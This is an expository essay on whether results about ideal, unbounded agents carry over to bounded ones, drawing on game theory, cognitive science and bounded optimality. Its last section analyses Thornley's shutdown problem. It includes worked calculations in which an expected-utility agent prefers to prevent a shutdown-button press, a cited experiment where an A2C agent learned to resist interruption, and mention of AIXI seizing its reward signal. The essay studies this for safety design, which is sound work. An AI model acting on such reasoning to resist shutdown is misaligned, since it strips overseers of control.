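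Ronald Laymon proposed in 1991 that an idealisation is trustworthy if a real system behaves more like the ideal one as its conditions approach the ideal conditions. Ignoring drag on a falling body meets this condition, because halving the drag roughly halves the error after one second. Some planning problems meet it too. With a discount factor of 0.5, each extra timestep of search halves the most that an agent can lose by stopping early.

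The forking maze fails this test. If the prize is behind the fiftieth fork, a planner that searches 49 forks ahead cannot find it, so it chooses its first turn no better than one that searches a single fork ahead. A planner that searches all 50 always chooses correctly. More computation does not help until the search reaches the prize, so the ideal agent's success does not show what a very powerful planner would do.

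### When the conclusion survives a different assumption

If theorists cannot remove a false assumption, they can replace it with another and see whether the conclusion still follows. The ecologist Richard Levins recommended this in 1966, with the slogan that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". William Wimsatt later treated it as one case of a general way to tell real things from artefacts, which is to look for what shows up by several different routes. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, turned the idea into a procedure:

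1. Collect varied models of the same thing and look for a result that they share.
2. Find the common structure that produces the result in each.
3. Interpret that structure as a claim about the world, of the form "other things being equal, if this structure is present, this result follows".
4. Find out which changes break the link.

His main example is a model of predators and prey that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, and their averages over time are

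average predators = prey growth rate / capture rate

average prey = predator death rate / (capture rate × conversion rate)

where the conversion rate is the number of new predators per prey caught. Now suppose that a farmer sprays a pesticide that kills both. It lowers the growth rate of the prey, say from 1 to 0.8, and raises the death rate of the predators, say from 0.5 to 0.7. The average number of predators falls by 20 per cent, and the average number of prey rises by 40 per cent. The farmer who sprays to get rid of the prey ends up with more of them.

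The simple model falsely treats the prey's food as unlimited. If the land can support only four times the original average number of prey, the same spraying cuts the predators by 31 per cent and again raises the prey by 40 per cent. The result also holds when there is a limit to how much each predator can eat. The simple model's endless cycles, however, disappear as soon as the prey's food is limited.

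### Can false models vouch for one another?

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that if every model in a set is false, a result they share may be false too. Weisberg grants this for arbitrary sets of models. But a robust result says only that if a certain structure is present, a certain outcome follows, and scientists still have to find out by observation whether that structure is present.

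Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova took the objection further in 2011. They argued that modellers replace a few false assumptions but leave others in every version, so agreement among the versions can't show that the remaining ones are harmless. The models also tend to use the same techniques, which makes them less independent than they look. *Robustness Redux* (Odenbaugh 2013) presents the objection as a dilemma. If the new assumption is true, the modeller could simply have used it and had no need of robustness. If it is another idealisation, the modeller still has a false assumption to justify.

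Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that every model contains false assumptions, so a standard that requires replacing them all would rule out every model. They distinguish a model's *substantial* assumptions, which describe the causes at work, from its *tractability* assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. For example, economists have shown that firms cluster together when transport is cheap, among other conditions. The result holds whether they assume that transport costs rise linearly with distance or that part of the cargo melts away in transit, like an iceberg. Both assumptions are false, but in different ways, so the result probably doesn't depend on either falsehood. Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that comparing models in this way doesn't help if nobody in a field ever questions some core assumption.

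A set of false assumptions can do better if together they cover every possibility, and *Idealizations and Partitions* defends this kind of idealisation. For example, if the ring road is the better choice whether the bridge is open or closed, the driver can choose it without knowing which is true.

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues against the intuition that agreement among models would be a remarkable coincidence if their shared conclusion were false. If several bathroom scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs that much, because the weight causes the readings. But the facts about foxes and rabbits do not cause anything in an ecologist's equations, so even if the conclusion is true, its truth alone doesn't explain why several false models agree on it.

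The standard theory of probability assumes that agents have unlimited computation, which hides a benefit that robustness analysis has for people, whose computation is limited. McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued in 2025 that deriving a result from a model can't support it, because the derivation is a logical truth and a perfectly rational agent was certain of it all along. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that this holds only for an agent that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Real modellers don't know in advance which assumptions a result needs, so when they derive it without one of them, they have reason to be more confident that it depends on the others.

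Harris and Lehtinen can both be right. Robustness analysis shows which assumptions a result depends on, but not whether they are true, and it can test only the assumptions that someone has varied. In the cinema coupon example, the sophisticated agent has an incentive on the first Saturday to make a binding promise to wait for the last film. Robustness analysis would test whether the agent still has that incentive when the example is changed.

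| Version of the coupon-holder | Value she puts on a promise to wait | Value she expects without it | Incentive to promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees her choices, counts later films at 0.5 | 6.5 | 3 | yes |
| Foresees her choices, counts later films at 0.4 | 5.2 | 3 | yes |
| Foresees her choices, counts later films at 0.55 | 7.15 | 3 | yes |
| Naive, counts later films at 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | no |
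| Looks one Saturday ahead, counts later films at 0.5 | none, as she ignores the last film | 3 | no |

The first three versions agree, but in all of them the agent foresees every later choice perfectly. Their agreement shows that the exact discount does not matter much, but it is not evidence about people with less foresight. For example, the naive agent sees no point in a promise because she expects to wait anyway, and the agent who looks only one Saturday ahead does not consider the film the promise is about.

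### Questions to ask of a result about an ideal agent

- Is the result about how well the agent can do, which action it takes, or what it has an incentive to do?
- Where does the argument use unlimited computation, and could a bounded agent reach the same conclusion by a shorter route?
- Would limits on computation create incentives that the ideal agent can't have, such as an incentive to get help with thinking?
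- If the assumption changes the result, does anyone know in which direction or by how much, and does the error shrink steadily as the agent gets more computation?
- Has anyone derived the result for agents that plan differently, or only for ideal agents with different preferences?

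## Whether a model that cannot be run can predict or guide

Nobody will ever run the ideal agent over a long horizon, so a theorist who uses it needs some other reason to trust it. Which reasons are good depends on whether the theorist wants to predict what real agents will do, advise them, or understand what solving their problem involves. Critics have cited intractability to argue against using ideal agents for prediction and guidance, while defenders mostly justify them as an aid to understanding.

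### The case against prediction

The argument has three premises:

1. The problem that the ideal agent solves is intractable.
2. Real agents can't come close to solving an intractable problem.
3. Agents that can't solve a problem won't act as its solution prescribes.

If all three are true, real agents won't act as the ideal agent does.

Computer scientists have made this argument most forcefully against the *Nash equilibrium*, the standard prediction of game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player assigns a probability to each action, and nobody can do better on average by changing only their own probabilities. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, both players choose each action a third of the time. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, but his proof gives no fast way to find one.

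There may be no fast way to find an equilibrium. Imagine a road network with 2¹⁰⁰ junctions, too large for any map. Each junction has at most one road in and one road out, and a short program gives the junctions before and after it. A driver starts at a junction with a road out but no road in. She can never return to a junction, because the first has no road in and each later one has only the road she arrived on, so she must eventually reach a dead end. But she might pass 10³⁰ junctions first, and nobody knows a method that reliably finds a dead end much faster. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium of a four-player game is as hard as this kind of problem, which computer scientists call PPAD-complete. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved the same for two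 players. Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems take more than polynomial time, but most theorists believe they do.

If players move in turn and see everything that has happened, backward induction finds an equilibrium in one pass over the game tree, so the difficulty is the size of the tree. Finding an equilibrium when players move at the same time can be hard even if the whole game fits in a modest table.

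The computer scientist Kamal Jain summed up the objection: "If your laptop can't find it then neither can the market." A market has many more processors than a laptop, but against exponential growth they help about as little as a faster machine helps the driver. Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that if economists think the existence of equilibria matters to debates about free markets, they should think the difficulty of finding them matters too.

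Psychologists have a similar argument. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (Van Rooij, 2008) examines the view that human mental abilities are limited to what a mind can compute with realistic resources. On this view, a theory must be wrong if it requires people to solve an intractable problem to do something they do in seconds.

### Hard cases and typical cases

The first reply is that a problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases people meet. Roughgarden (2009), in *Computing Equilibria*, takes this objection seriously but doubts that studying random games is the way to answer it, because a game with randomly chosen payoffs almost never has the structure that makes real games interesting. He prefers to identify that structure and ask whether it makes the problem easier. In a *zero-sum* game, for instance, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and linear programming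 finds an equilibrium in polynomial time.

Hard games are not isolated exceptions, though. If they were, changing a hard game's payoffs slightly at random would usually produce an easy one. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that even with such changes, no algorithm is fast on average unless every PPAD problem has a fast randomised algorithm.

Van Rooij also thinks that requiring polynomial time is too strict. In a talk for the University of Groningen's *Grolog/AI event* (2014), she proposed that mental abilities need only be *fixed-parameter tractable*, which means that the work may grow exponentially with some feature of the problem as long as it grows only polynomially with everything else. If that feature stays small in everyday life, people can do the work. Suppose the driver has 50 timesteps and 1,000 states, and that k streets may open or close. Dynamic programming then takes about 2ᵏ million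 evaluations, if we count 20 per state as before. With three such streets, her machine needs 8 thousandths of a second. With 20 it needs about 17 minutes, and with 100 it would never finish. A theory that treats her as an ideal planner could therefore be right in a city with three such streets but not in one with 100.

An economist who observes behaviour may not know which game the players think they are in. *On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior* (2013) therefore studies when observed play fits the equilibrium of some game that is easy to solve. When it does, the general difficulty of computing equilibria is no objection to explaining the play as an equilibrium. But this shows only that an easy explanation exists. The players may have been in a harder game and acted as they did for another reason.

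### Coming close to the solution

Real agents might also solve the problem approximately. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. For a fixed ε and two players with n actions each, an algorithm can find one in about nˡᵒᵍ ⁿ steps, ignoring constants. That is roughly 2,000 steps for ten actions and 10³⁰ for a thousand. According to Roughgarden's later lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Aviad Rubinstein proved, under a stronger assumption than the usual ones, that no method can be much faster when ε is small enough. Approximation therefore keeps the prediction plausible for small games, and for large games with helpful structure.

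Another problem with this reply is that an agent can get nearly the best possible payoff while acting quite differently from the ideal agent. For example, the player in Cayley's puzzle who looks one draw ahead loses very little on average but sometimes keeps a ticket that the ideal player would not. An approximate equilibrium may likewise be far from an exact one. So approximation can support predictions of how well agents will do, but not necessarily of what they will do.

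### Acting as if one had calculated

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known reply to the third premise in 1953. An expert billiards player makes shots as if he had worked out the angles and forces with complicated formulas, although he has not. Economists can likewise predict that firms will act as if they had calculated how to maximise profit. Friedman added that competition tends to remove firms that act otherwise. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford later defended theories of ideal reasoning in the same way. They pointed out that birds fly without knowing aerodynamics, and that people can behave well without doing the calculations that would show their behaviour is best.

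van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, distinguish five things that "as if" could mean here and argue that none of them removes the difficulty.

- **The agent gets the answer without computing.** The usual example is a soap film that supposedly finds the shortest network connecting several points. That problem is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. But nobody has shown that soap films, or any other physical system, can reliably solve large NP-hard problems quickly.
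- **The agent computes unconsciously.** An unconscious calculation is still a calculation, so the same limits apply.
- **Evolution or learning did the work in advance.** That work also takes time, and the agent has to store the results, which is impossible for a policy as long as the driver's.
- **The agent uses a rule of thumb.** A rule of thumb that sometimes gives a different answer is solving a different problem. van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, recommend changing the theory to describe that problem instead.
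- **The agent approximates.** For many intractable problems, good approximations are intractable too.

These replies count against the claim that people match the ideal agent in every possible case. Friedman's billiards player doesn't need to, because he has practised for years on similar tables and meets only a tiny fraction of all conceivable shots. Similarly, a commuter who has learned from experience to take the road the ideal agent would take will probably take it tomorrow, but her record is weak evidence of what she will do the first time the bridge closes.

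An "as if" prediction therefore depends on a process that brings behaviour into line with the ideal, and that process can fail. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* reports a proof that no method of adjusting strategies in response to earlier rounds leads quickly to even an approximate equilibrium in every game. Economists who predict an equilibrium therefore have to explain what feature of that particular game would let players reach it quickly.

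A wrong prediction can still be useful. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, suggests that psychologists compare people with ideal models partly to discover where they differ, because systematic differences can reveal limits on memory or computation. For example, Huys and colleagues knew which choices a full search would have produced, so they could recognise that the volunteers tended to stop planning after a large loss.

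### The case against guidance

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can": nobody is obliged to do what they are unable to do. Applied to the ideal agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. Rationality requires only what an agent can do.
2. To choose the action with the highest expected utility, an agent must work out which action that is.
3. In an intractable problem, a bounded agent can't work it out or do anything useful in that direction.

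It follows that rationality doesn't require a bounded agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility.

The driver can take the best road without working out which one it is. If it is the ring road, she can turn onto it as easily as onto any other. In the same sense, a thief can open a safe with a million possible combinations, since he can dial any of them. But telling him to "dial the right combination" is useless if he doesn't know it, and telling her to "take the best road" may be no better. One could defend the claim that she ought to take the ring road in this way, but only by giving up the claim that it guides her.

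### A standard for choices and a procedure for making them

A better reply is to distinguish between two things a theory of rationality might provide, a *standard* for what makes a choice good and a *procedure* for choosing. Eugene Bales drew this distinction for utilitarianism in 1971. Critics had complained that nobody can add up all the consequences of an action before acting. Bales answered that utilitarianism could be correct about which actions are right and still be a poor method of deciding.

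The solution to a game can be useful for judging moves even when it is not a practical way to choose them. Takizawa's solution of Othello can show that a club player's move threw away a draw, though she could not have done that calculation at the board and would have been foolish to try. She does better by following rules of thumb, such as taking corners, and the solution can help her find out which of those rules are reliable.

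Jennifer Carr defended ideal norms in epistemology on related grounds in 2022. On her view, what "rational" and "ought" mean depends on which of a thinker's limits the speaker holds fixed. One speaker, ignoring human limits, can truly say that a person ought to believe every consequence of what she already believes, and another who takes those limits into account can truly deny it, because they are answering different questions.

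But a standard that nobody can ever apply gives no guidance, even indirectly. Othello players can learn from the solution because someone computed it. If the driver has an unrelated utility for each of 4⁵⁰ routes, nobody can tell her how good her choice was. The standard may still be correct, but it will not help her choose a procedure. At most, she could test procedures on shorter trips, where a full calculation is possible, and hope the results carry over.

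### Getting closer to an ideal

In a 2019 book on degrees of rationality, Julia Staffel argued that an unreachable ideal can still be useful, because thinkers who can't be perfectly coherent can benefit from becoming less incoherent. This matters because coherent beliefs are themselves hard to compute. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that in a network of yes/no events with known links between them, it is NP-hard even to determine whether a given event has any chance of happening.

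Suppose the driver gives a probability of 0.6 to the bridge being open and 0.6 to its being closed. The two should add up to 1. If she pays 60p for each of two bets, one that returns £1 if the bridge is open and one that returns £1 if it is closed, she loses 20p either way. We can also measure her inaccuracy by adding the squares of the two errors, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0.

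| Probability of open | Probability of closed | Certain loss | Inaccuracy if open | Inaccuracy if closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 20p | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 10p | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 10p | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Moving both probabilities halfway to 0.5 halves her certain loss and makes her more accurate whether the bridge is open or closed. Lowering only the second probability also halves her certain loss, but makes her less accurate if the bridge is closed. So a partial improvement is guaranteed to help only if it goes in the right direction.

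The ideal is harder to use as a guide in planning. In a problem like the forking maze, an agent may know it should get closer to the ideal but be unable to tell whether it is doing so.

### Bounded rationality and bounded optimality

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, thought that a theory of rational choice should start from the limits of the chooser. In 1955 he described an agent who takes the first option that is good enough, a method he later called *satisficing*. The student selling her bicycle could accept the first offer of at least £50. She wouldn't need to know the probabilities of later offers, and she could lower the figure if the first offers disappointed her. Simon's *bounded rationality* covers any account of choice that takes such limits seriously. On such an account, people can do what they ought to do, but the account doesn't explain why the figure should be £50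 rather than £40.

In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a precise answer, *bounded optimality*. They asked which program a given machine should run, instead of which action an agent should take. If L is the set of programs that machine M can run, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = the program l in L with the highest V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in environment E. Time spent thinking counts, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs.

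Suppose the driver must wait at each of 50 junctions while her machine searches the road ahead, and searching further shortens her drive as follows.

| Junctions searched | Driving time | Total time spent thinking | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46 minutes | 3 seconds | 46 minutes |
| 7 | 44 minutes | 56 seconds | 45 minutes |
| 8 | 43 minutes | 18 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 9 | 42 minutes | 6 hours | 6.7 hours |

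If these are the only programs available, she should use the one that searches seven junctions ahead. It will sometimes pick a worse road than a deeper search would, but no other program on the list gets her home sooner.

The exact best program could depend on trivial details of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program is *asymptotically* bounded-optimal if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as any program does on the original machine.

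Someone still has to find the program, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues object that optimisation "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added". In *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, for example, Hyland (2026) models agents who weigh utility against the mental effort of departing from their habits and prior beliefs. His algorithm for finding their best policy still takes time exponential in the horizon.

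Psychologists often answer that evolution found the program for us. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, examined three theories of this kind. One holds that people make the best use of limited resources, another that they use a toolbox of simple rules, and the third that the mind is divided into specialised modules. Rich and colleagues proved that for all three, the problem evolution would have to solve is itself intractable, so appealing to evolution doesn't remove the difficulty.

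Bounded optimality therefore faces a version of the objection it was meant to answer. The machine can run the best program, but perhaps nobody can identify it, just as a thief can dial a safe's combination but doesn't know which one is right. Bounded optimality is still more useful in practice, because a designer can spend months on a program that will then make millions of decisions. The designer can also compare several programs by running them, whereas nobody can run the ideal agent.

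### The case from understanding

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the study of agents that nobody could run, which he calls *unbounded analysis*. His central argument can be put like this:

1. A method that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one.
2. So if nobody can describe a method that would work on an unlimited computer, nobody can describe one that would work on a real computer.
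3. People who can't describe any method at all are confused about what solving the problem involves.

Describing an unbounded method is therefore progress, even if nobody can use it.

Yudkowsky's main example is chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a person hidden inside. But he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and chess moves do not. He had noticed that the possible moves branch, but not that a machine could examine all the branches. Claude Shannon described how to do this in 1950. Because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, the tree of possible games is finite, and a machine could in principle work back from the final positions. Another 47 years and several new ideas followed before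 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match.

Another of Yudkowsky's reasons is that an exact definition lets people agree on what follows from an idea. When critics argued that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that they had misunderstood the proposal. He also argues that more capable agents may come to resemble the ideal more closely, as chess programs did when they lost their early quirks. He added that the AI of the time was too limited to show some of the behaviour that worried him, but this reason has weakened as AI has improved.

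The first premise is hard to dispute, but machine learning casts doubt on the step to understanding. Programmers can train a network to recognise cats without being able to write down what makes something a picture of a cat. The trained network works, and would also work on an unlimited computer, but its builders may still not understand how it solves the problem. So understanding is not always needed to build something that works. Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds for people who want to know why a system works, or whether it will keep working.

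An unbounded method like backward induction can still contribute something, because its recursion for V defines the quantity that practical planners estimate. Without this definition, a programmer could not say what a learned value W is meant to estimate, or what it means for W to be wrong.

### What can go wrong when nobody can run the code

Yudkowsky concedes that unbounded analysis has pitfalls. The classic one is that some mistakes go unnoticed because the code can never run. A programmer who leaves out a necessary step usually finds out when the program crashes or does something absurd, but a theorist has to find the missing step by thinking. For instance, AIXI's original formula for long-run value counted only futures in which the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter had to deal with this by mathematical analysis, since no test run could have exposed it.

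A theorist can also assume away the difficult part of a problem. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. If the first agent can simulate the second exactly, it can check what the successor will do. But to run that simulation it must be larger than its successor, so the solution doesn't apply to an agent building something as capable as itself. It also doesn't explain how an agent could trust a successor whose actions it can't foresee in detail.

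The theorist may instead give the difficult part a symbol and carry on. Someone might define an agent's utility as the effects of its actions on the outside world plus R, where R stands for the effects on its own hardware. Unless they say how to calculate R, nobody could write the program even for an unlimited computer. Yudkowsky regards a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign of both mistakes.

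His remedy is to state exactly what the solution left out and require the next solution to include it. This works when the theorist notices the omission, but it does not guarantee that a result about the finished model holds for agents with limited computation. Showing that requires a separate argument.

### What carries over to bounded agents

If an ideal agent with unlimited computation cannot achieve something, no bounded agent in the same setting can either, because every policy a bounded agent can carry out is also available to the ideal agent. Suppose the bridge is closed on half of all mornings, at random, and the driver cannot find out before she reaches it. No amount of computation will make her predictions about the bridge right more than half the time.

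"The same setting" is an important condition, because a driver with a radio may beat an ideal agent without one. The proof must also cover every policy, not just those that a particular rule of choice would select. In the cinema coupon example, the agent who uses backward induction doesn't wait past the first Saturday, while the naive agent waits until the third. The ideal agent could have waited too, and only its rule of choice prevented it.

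| What a theorist has proved about the ideal agent | Does it hold for a bounded agent? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No policy achieves the goal | yes | predicting the bridge without information |
| Some policy achieves the goal | not necessarily | playing chess perfectly |
| It will take a certain action | not necessarily | drawing again when holding the 3 in Cayley's puzzle |
| It will not take a certain action | not necessarily | paying for a faster computer |

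Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, uses the safe inference to study the cost of making AI systems share human aims. He considers N agents, some human and some AI, who must agree on M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until any two of them expect nearly the same score on each objective, to within ε, with high probability. Nayebi proved that, in the worst case, they must exchange at least on the order of

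M × N² × log(1/ε) bits

however they organise the conversation. Leaving out the constant, five agents with ten objectives and an ε of one thousandth need about 2,500 bits. Doubling the number of agents quadruples this, and doubling the number of objectives doubles it.

The proof gives the agents unlimited computation, so the bound also applies to agents with less. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. But the bound is only proportional to the number of objectives, so this conclusion requires that number to be astronomically large. His stronger bound also grows with the number of states, which can be huge, but it covers a narrower class of conversations.

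In the talk *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) turned the inference into a practical rule to avoid whatever is already inefficient for ideal agents. The rule goes further than the proof. A worst-case bound shows that some combinations of beliefs and objectives are inefficient for such agents, but the people designing a particular system may face an easier one.

Nayebi's results also show why the inference fails in the other direction. Suppose two agents have one objective, start from shared prior beliefs, and accept an error and a failure probability of one half. Leaving out constants, he guarantees that ideal agents need at most about 2,000 messages. For bounded agents who must converse almost as ideal agents would, the guaranteed maximum is a number of basic operations written as a 1 followed by about 19 trillion zeros.

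That figure is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that bounded agents need that long. But Nayebi also proved a lower limit for bounded agents who learn about one another's beliefs by drawing random samples. Two such agents may disagree only about a state so improbable that samples almost never include it. In his worst case, the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of states, reaching about 5 × 10²¹ for 50 states, again leaving out constants. The number of messages that ideal agents need grows only in proportion to the number of states.

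## An example: the incentive to avoid shutdown

One result about whether an AI agent would interfere with its own off switch needs a separate argument before it applies to bounded agents. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is easy for DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, because it doesn't know that anyone could switch it off. Thornley is concerned with agents that know about the button and can influence whether it's pressed.

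### The First Theorem

Suppose an agent has three actions:

- *Leave* the button alone, in which case humans press it with probability g.
- *Prevent*, which means trying to stop a press and lowers the probability to f.
- *Cause*, which means trying to bring about a press and raises the probability to h.

These probabilities are the agent's own estimates, with f < g < h. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down immediately. Otherwise, it carries on. Its action changes the chances of these two outcomes but not what happens after either.

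Let P be the lottery that the agent expects if someone presses the button, and U the lottery it expects if nobody does. Thornley proved that an agent that prefers U to P will reliably choose Prevent, and an agent that prefers P to U will reliably choose Cause, if it meets six conditions. (An agent *weakly prefers* X to Y if it either prefers X or is indifferent between them.)

1. *Option Set Independence*: whether the agent weakly prefers X to Y doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
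2. *Backward Induction*: for each action it could take now and each state that could follow, the agent predicts what it would choose at the next timestep. It uses these predictions to work out which lottery each present action gives it.
3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Leave, Prevent or Cause.
4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: if the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other.
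5. *Transitivity*: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
6. *Better Chances*: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a smaller one.

By Backward Induction, the agent treats Prevent as a lottery that gives P with probability f and U with probability 1 − f. It treats Leave and Cause the same way, with probabilities g and h of P. Shutting down after Prevent and shutting down after Leave are different outcomes, because a trajectory includes the agent's past actions. The two indifference conditions make the agent indifferent between shutting down after one action and shutting down after another, and likewise for carrying on. By Transitivity, one P and one U can then stand for the outcomes of all three actions. If the agent prefers U to P, then by Better Chances it prefers the action that makes U most likely,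 which is Prevent. Option Set Independence ensures that preferences between two actions still hold when all three are available.

The conditions don't require the agent to maximise expected utility, but an agent that does so makes a simple example. Let f = 0.1, g = 0.5 and h = 0.9, and suppose that carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4:

Prevent: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4

Leave: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7

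Cause: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6

Prevent beats Leave by (g − f) times the difference in value between carrying on and shutting down, or 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Since g − f is always positive, the agent's choice depends only on which of the two outcomes it thinks is better. An agent with rough estimates therefore chooses the same action as the ideal agent unless its errors are large enough to reverse the ranking of two outcomes whose values differ by 6.

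| Estimated value of carrying on | Estimated value of shutting down | Choice | Most it would pay to choose Prevent over Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (exact) | 4 (exact) | Prevent | 2.4 |
| 15 | 9 | Prevent | 2.4 |
| 6 | 4 | Prevent | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4 | Cause | nothing |

The result holds despite such large errors because the agent loses nothing by preventing a press. If the loss were more than 2.4, the ideal agent would choose Leave. An agent that thinks carrying on is worth only 6 would switch to Leave once the loss exceeded 0.8. When preventing a press involves a loss, the agent must therefore estimate the size of the difference as well as its sign.

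### How much calculation the theorem assumes

Whether a theorem with Backward Induction among its conditions applies to any real agent depends on how we read that condition.

On a strict reading, the agent must work out its next choice by the full recursion, which no physical agent could do over a long horizon on a tree like the driver's. On a loose reading, the agent only has to predict its next choice, and a guess or a learned value is enough. With three actions and two possible next states, it needs six predictions, whatever the horizon, and three of these are trivial because in them the agent has shut down.

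Thornley intends the loose reading. He writes that he is only supposing the agent "can think at least one timestep ahead", and that its lotteries represent its own beliefs. His proof uses the agent's prediction of U but not the method that produced it, and the prediction doesn't have to be right. The naive coupon-holder, who wrongly expects to wait for the last film, meets the condition because she predicts her later choices and acts on the prediction.

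With unlimited computation, the agent would compare U with P accurately. A bounded agent that gets the comparison wrong may choose Cause where the ideal agent would choose Prevent. But for many goals the comparison is easy. An agent that wants to discover facts can see that it will find none after it shuts down, even if it doesn't know which facts it would otherwise find. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This argument, like the one that solves the race to 100, is short enough for a bounded agent to use.

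Some agents don't predict anything when they choose. A Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest stored value, so how it responds to a shutdown button depends on what it learned in training. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, cite a 2017 experiment in which Jan Leike and colleagues trained two agents in a simple simulated world where they could be interrupted. Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to resist it.

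### Preferences about when to shut down

Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will often have a preference between carrying on and shutting down, a question the First Theorem leaves open. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and *Completeness*. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Under these conditions, if the agent has no preference between X and Y, and prefers Z to X, it also prefers Z to Y.

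Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short trajectory or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. Suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short trajectory and 2 in a long one. Then it must prefer 3 facts in a long trajectory to 3 in a short one, and 4 in a short trajectory to 2 in a long one. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory, so it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory.

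This argument works even over a short horizon, because the short trajectory could last one timestep and the long one could last two. The agent needs only a rule for comparing trajectories, such as counting facts, and doesn't have to find its best action.

The Third Theorem covers agents that must give up utility to influence the button. It represents a trajectory by the utility the agent gets at each timestep, and assumes that only these utilities and the time of shutdown matter to the agent. It also assumes the Second Theorem's three conditions. Thornley proved that if such an agent is at all patient, meaning that it will sometimes give up utility now for more later, it will in some cases give up utility now to prevent or cause a later shutdown.

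Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts at timestep 2 than 50 at timestep 1, and doesn't care whether it shuts down right after timestep 1 or first spends a timestep finding nothing. Then it would rather find no facts at timestep 1 and 101 at timestep 2 than find 50 at timestep 1 and shut down, so it would give up those 50 facts to keep running for one more timestep.

The most an agent would give up to avoid shutdown depends on how heavily it discounts the future and how long it expects to keep running. The table extends the example to an agent that would find 101 facts at every extra timestep.

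| Discount factor per timestep | One extra timestep | Ten extra timesteps | No later shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.5 facts | 100.9 facts | 101 facts |
| 0.9 | 90.9 facts | 592 facts | 909 facts |
| 0.99 | 99.99 facts | 956 facts | 9,999 facts |

Two timesteps are enough for the theorem, but a long horizon can make a patient agent willing to give up a hundred times as much to avoid shutdown. To decide how much to give up, a bounded agent must estimate what it would achieve in the distant future, so its limits affect the amount more than whether it will give up anything at all.

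Impatient agents would sacrifice less to avoid shutdown, but they would also be less useful. Each action starts a new timestep, so Thornley expects an agent that cares only about the next timestep to appear to flail wildly.

### What happens when someone asks the agent to stop

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) denies that Thornley's result by itself gives much reason to fear that agents will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He mentions that some authors reject backward induction as a principle of choice, but he doesn't challenge it himself. His objections would apply equally to an agent with unlimited computation, because they concern what the agent believes and wants after someone has asked it to stop.

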